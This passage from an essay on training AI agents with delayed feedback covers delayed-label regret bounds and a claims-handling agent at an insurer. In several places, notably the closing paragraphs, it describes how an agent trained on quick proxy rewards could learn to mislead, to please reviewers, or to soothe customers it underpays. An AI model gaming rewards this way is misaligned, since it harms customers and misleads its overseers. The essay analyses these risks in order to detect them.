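They also argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. That seems right, but training on an inaccurate simulation can still teach the agent to make wrong decisions. If the insurer simulated appeals with a model that didn't account for the court ruling on slow leaks, the simulated ombudsman would uphold wrong refusals and training would reinforce them, even though the agent would have no reason to disguise them.

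### What waiting costs a learner

Training only on true outcomes avoids these problems, but the agent keeps making errors while it waits for them. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) calculate limits on the learner's regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the learner's total reward.

If the chance of a good result from each option stays the same over time, the delay adds a limited amount:

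expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × expected maximum of missing labels)

The gap is how much worse an option is than the best one. The last term uses the largest number of labels awaited for that option at any one time.

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 claims a day must choose between two sets of instructions, one with a 5% error rate and the other with 8%. With a 90-day delay, at most 90,000 labels are outstanding, so waiting adds no more than 0.03 × 90,000 = 2,700 errors. This equals the difference between instant and 90-day labels in the earlier table of alarms. Once the labels arrive, the insurer can choose the better instructions, and the delay stops adding errors.

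The cost is higher if the quality of the options can change in any way at all. For this case, Joulani and colleagues give the bound

expected regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f( n / (G + 1) )

where n is the number of decisions, G the expected maximum of missing labels and f the bound without delay. If f grows with the square root of n, as it typically does, the delay multiplies it by √(G + 1). With one decision a day and a 90-day delay, that is √91, or about 9.5.

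*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a tighter bound for learners that see only the result of the option they chose. The best possible bound on regret grows like √(TK) + √D, where T is the number of decisions, K the number of options and D the sum of all the delays. The delay is now an added term, but it still grows as delays accumulate. With two options, one decision a day for a year and a constant 90-day delay, the terms are √730 ≈ 27 and √32,850 ≈ 181. Both terms omit constants, so only their growth and rough relative size are meaningful, but the delay clearly adds more to the bound here than the choice between options.

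An insurer's situation probably lies between these cases, because policies and customers change, but seldom as unpredictably as the second case allows. The first bound also assumes that delays don't depend on whether the work was good, but the insurer's delays do. And the theory compares options that remain available. The insurer can still use a set of instructions when its label arrives, but a model's weights may have changed hundreds of times by then.

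One way to avoid this problem is to keep the agent's weights frozen and have it learn through a memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that work this way. They get feedback only after a task ends, and it tells them either whether they succeeded or what the right answer was, much like a resolved ticket or an expert review. An insurer could add a ruling from September to such a memory as a written lesson, even if a different version of the agent had handled the claim in March. But the feedback in the experiments is always correct and comes immediately after the task, so they don't test lessons that are months old and possibly out of date.

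### When a quick loop is worth having

*Position* (2026) argues for learning after release on the grounds that an agent in use is never optimal, so a firm that mostly ignores the rewards it receives and waits for people to decide on updates gives up improvements indefinitely. Cursor's repairs support this for visible faults. If a bad tool call stops a programmer's work, a five-hour loop can correct the fault long before a 90-day label would have revealed it.

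The evidence against quick feedback loops comes mainly from cases where the person giving feedback couldn't yet see what was wrong. Liang and colleagues' shoppers didn't know the television's resolution, and the insurer's customers don't know what the policy requires. A quick loop makes this worse because the agent has changed further by the time anyone learns the outcome. Whether to use one therefore depends less on its speed than on which serious faults show up in the reward before the next update.

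A firm can check part of this during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write short stories using a proxy reward model, and improves the reward model's instructions with written feedback from another language model that stands in for an expert. It periodically collects a few new expert scores to see whether they have begun to fall as the model is trained on the proxy reward. Similarly, the insurer could have adjusters rework a small random sample of claims. They shouldn't see the customers' reactions, and their verdicts shouldn't become part of the reward, since the agent could then learn to please the adjusters too.

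The insurer can still use outcomes to test the quick loop, even if each version is replaced before its labels arrive. It could stop training one version and give it a random 100 of each day's 1,000 claims, while the versions in the quick loop handle the rest. If the frozen version gets 5% wrong and those in the quick loop average 6%, an equally strict test needs about 4,600 claims from the frozen version, provided every claim eventually gets a label. Collecting those claims would take 46 days, so with a 90-day label delay the insurer would have its answer around day 136.

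If the quick loop had fewer angry replies and errors, the insurer would have good reason to continue it. If it had fewer angry replies but more errors, that would mean the agent had learned to soothe customers it was underpaying, and the insurer could return to the frozen version while fixing the reward.
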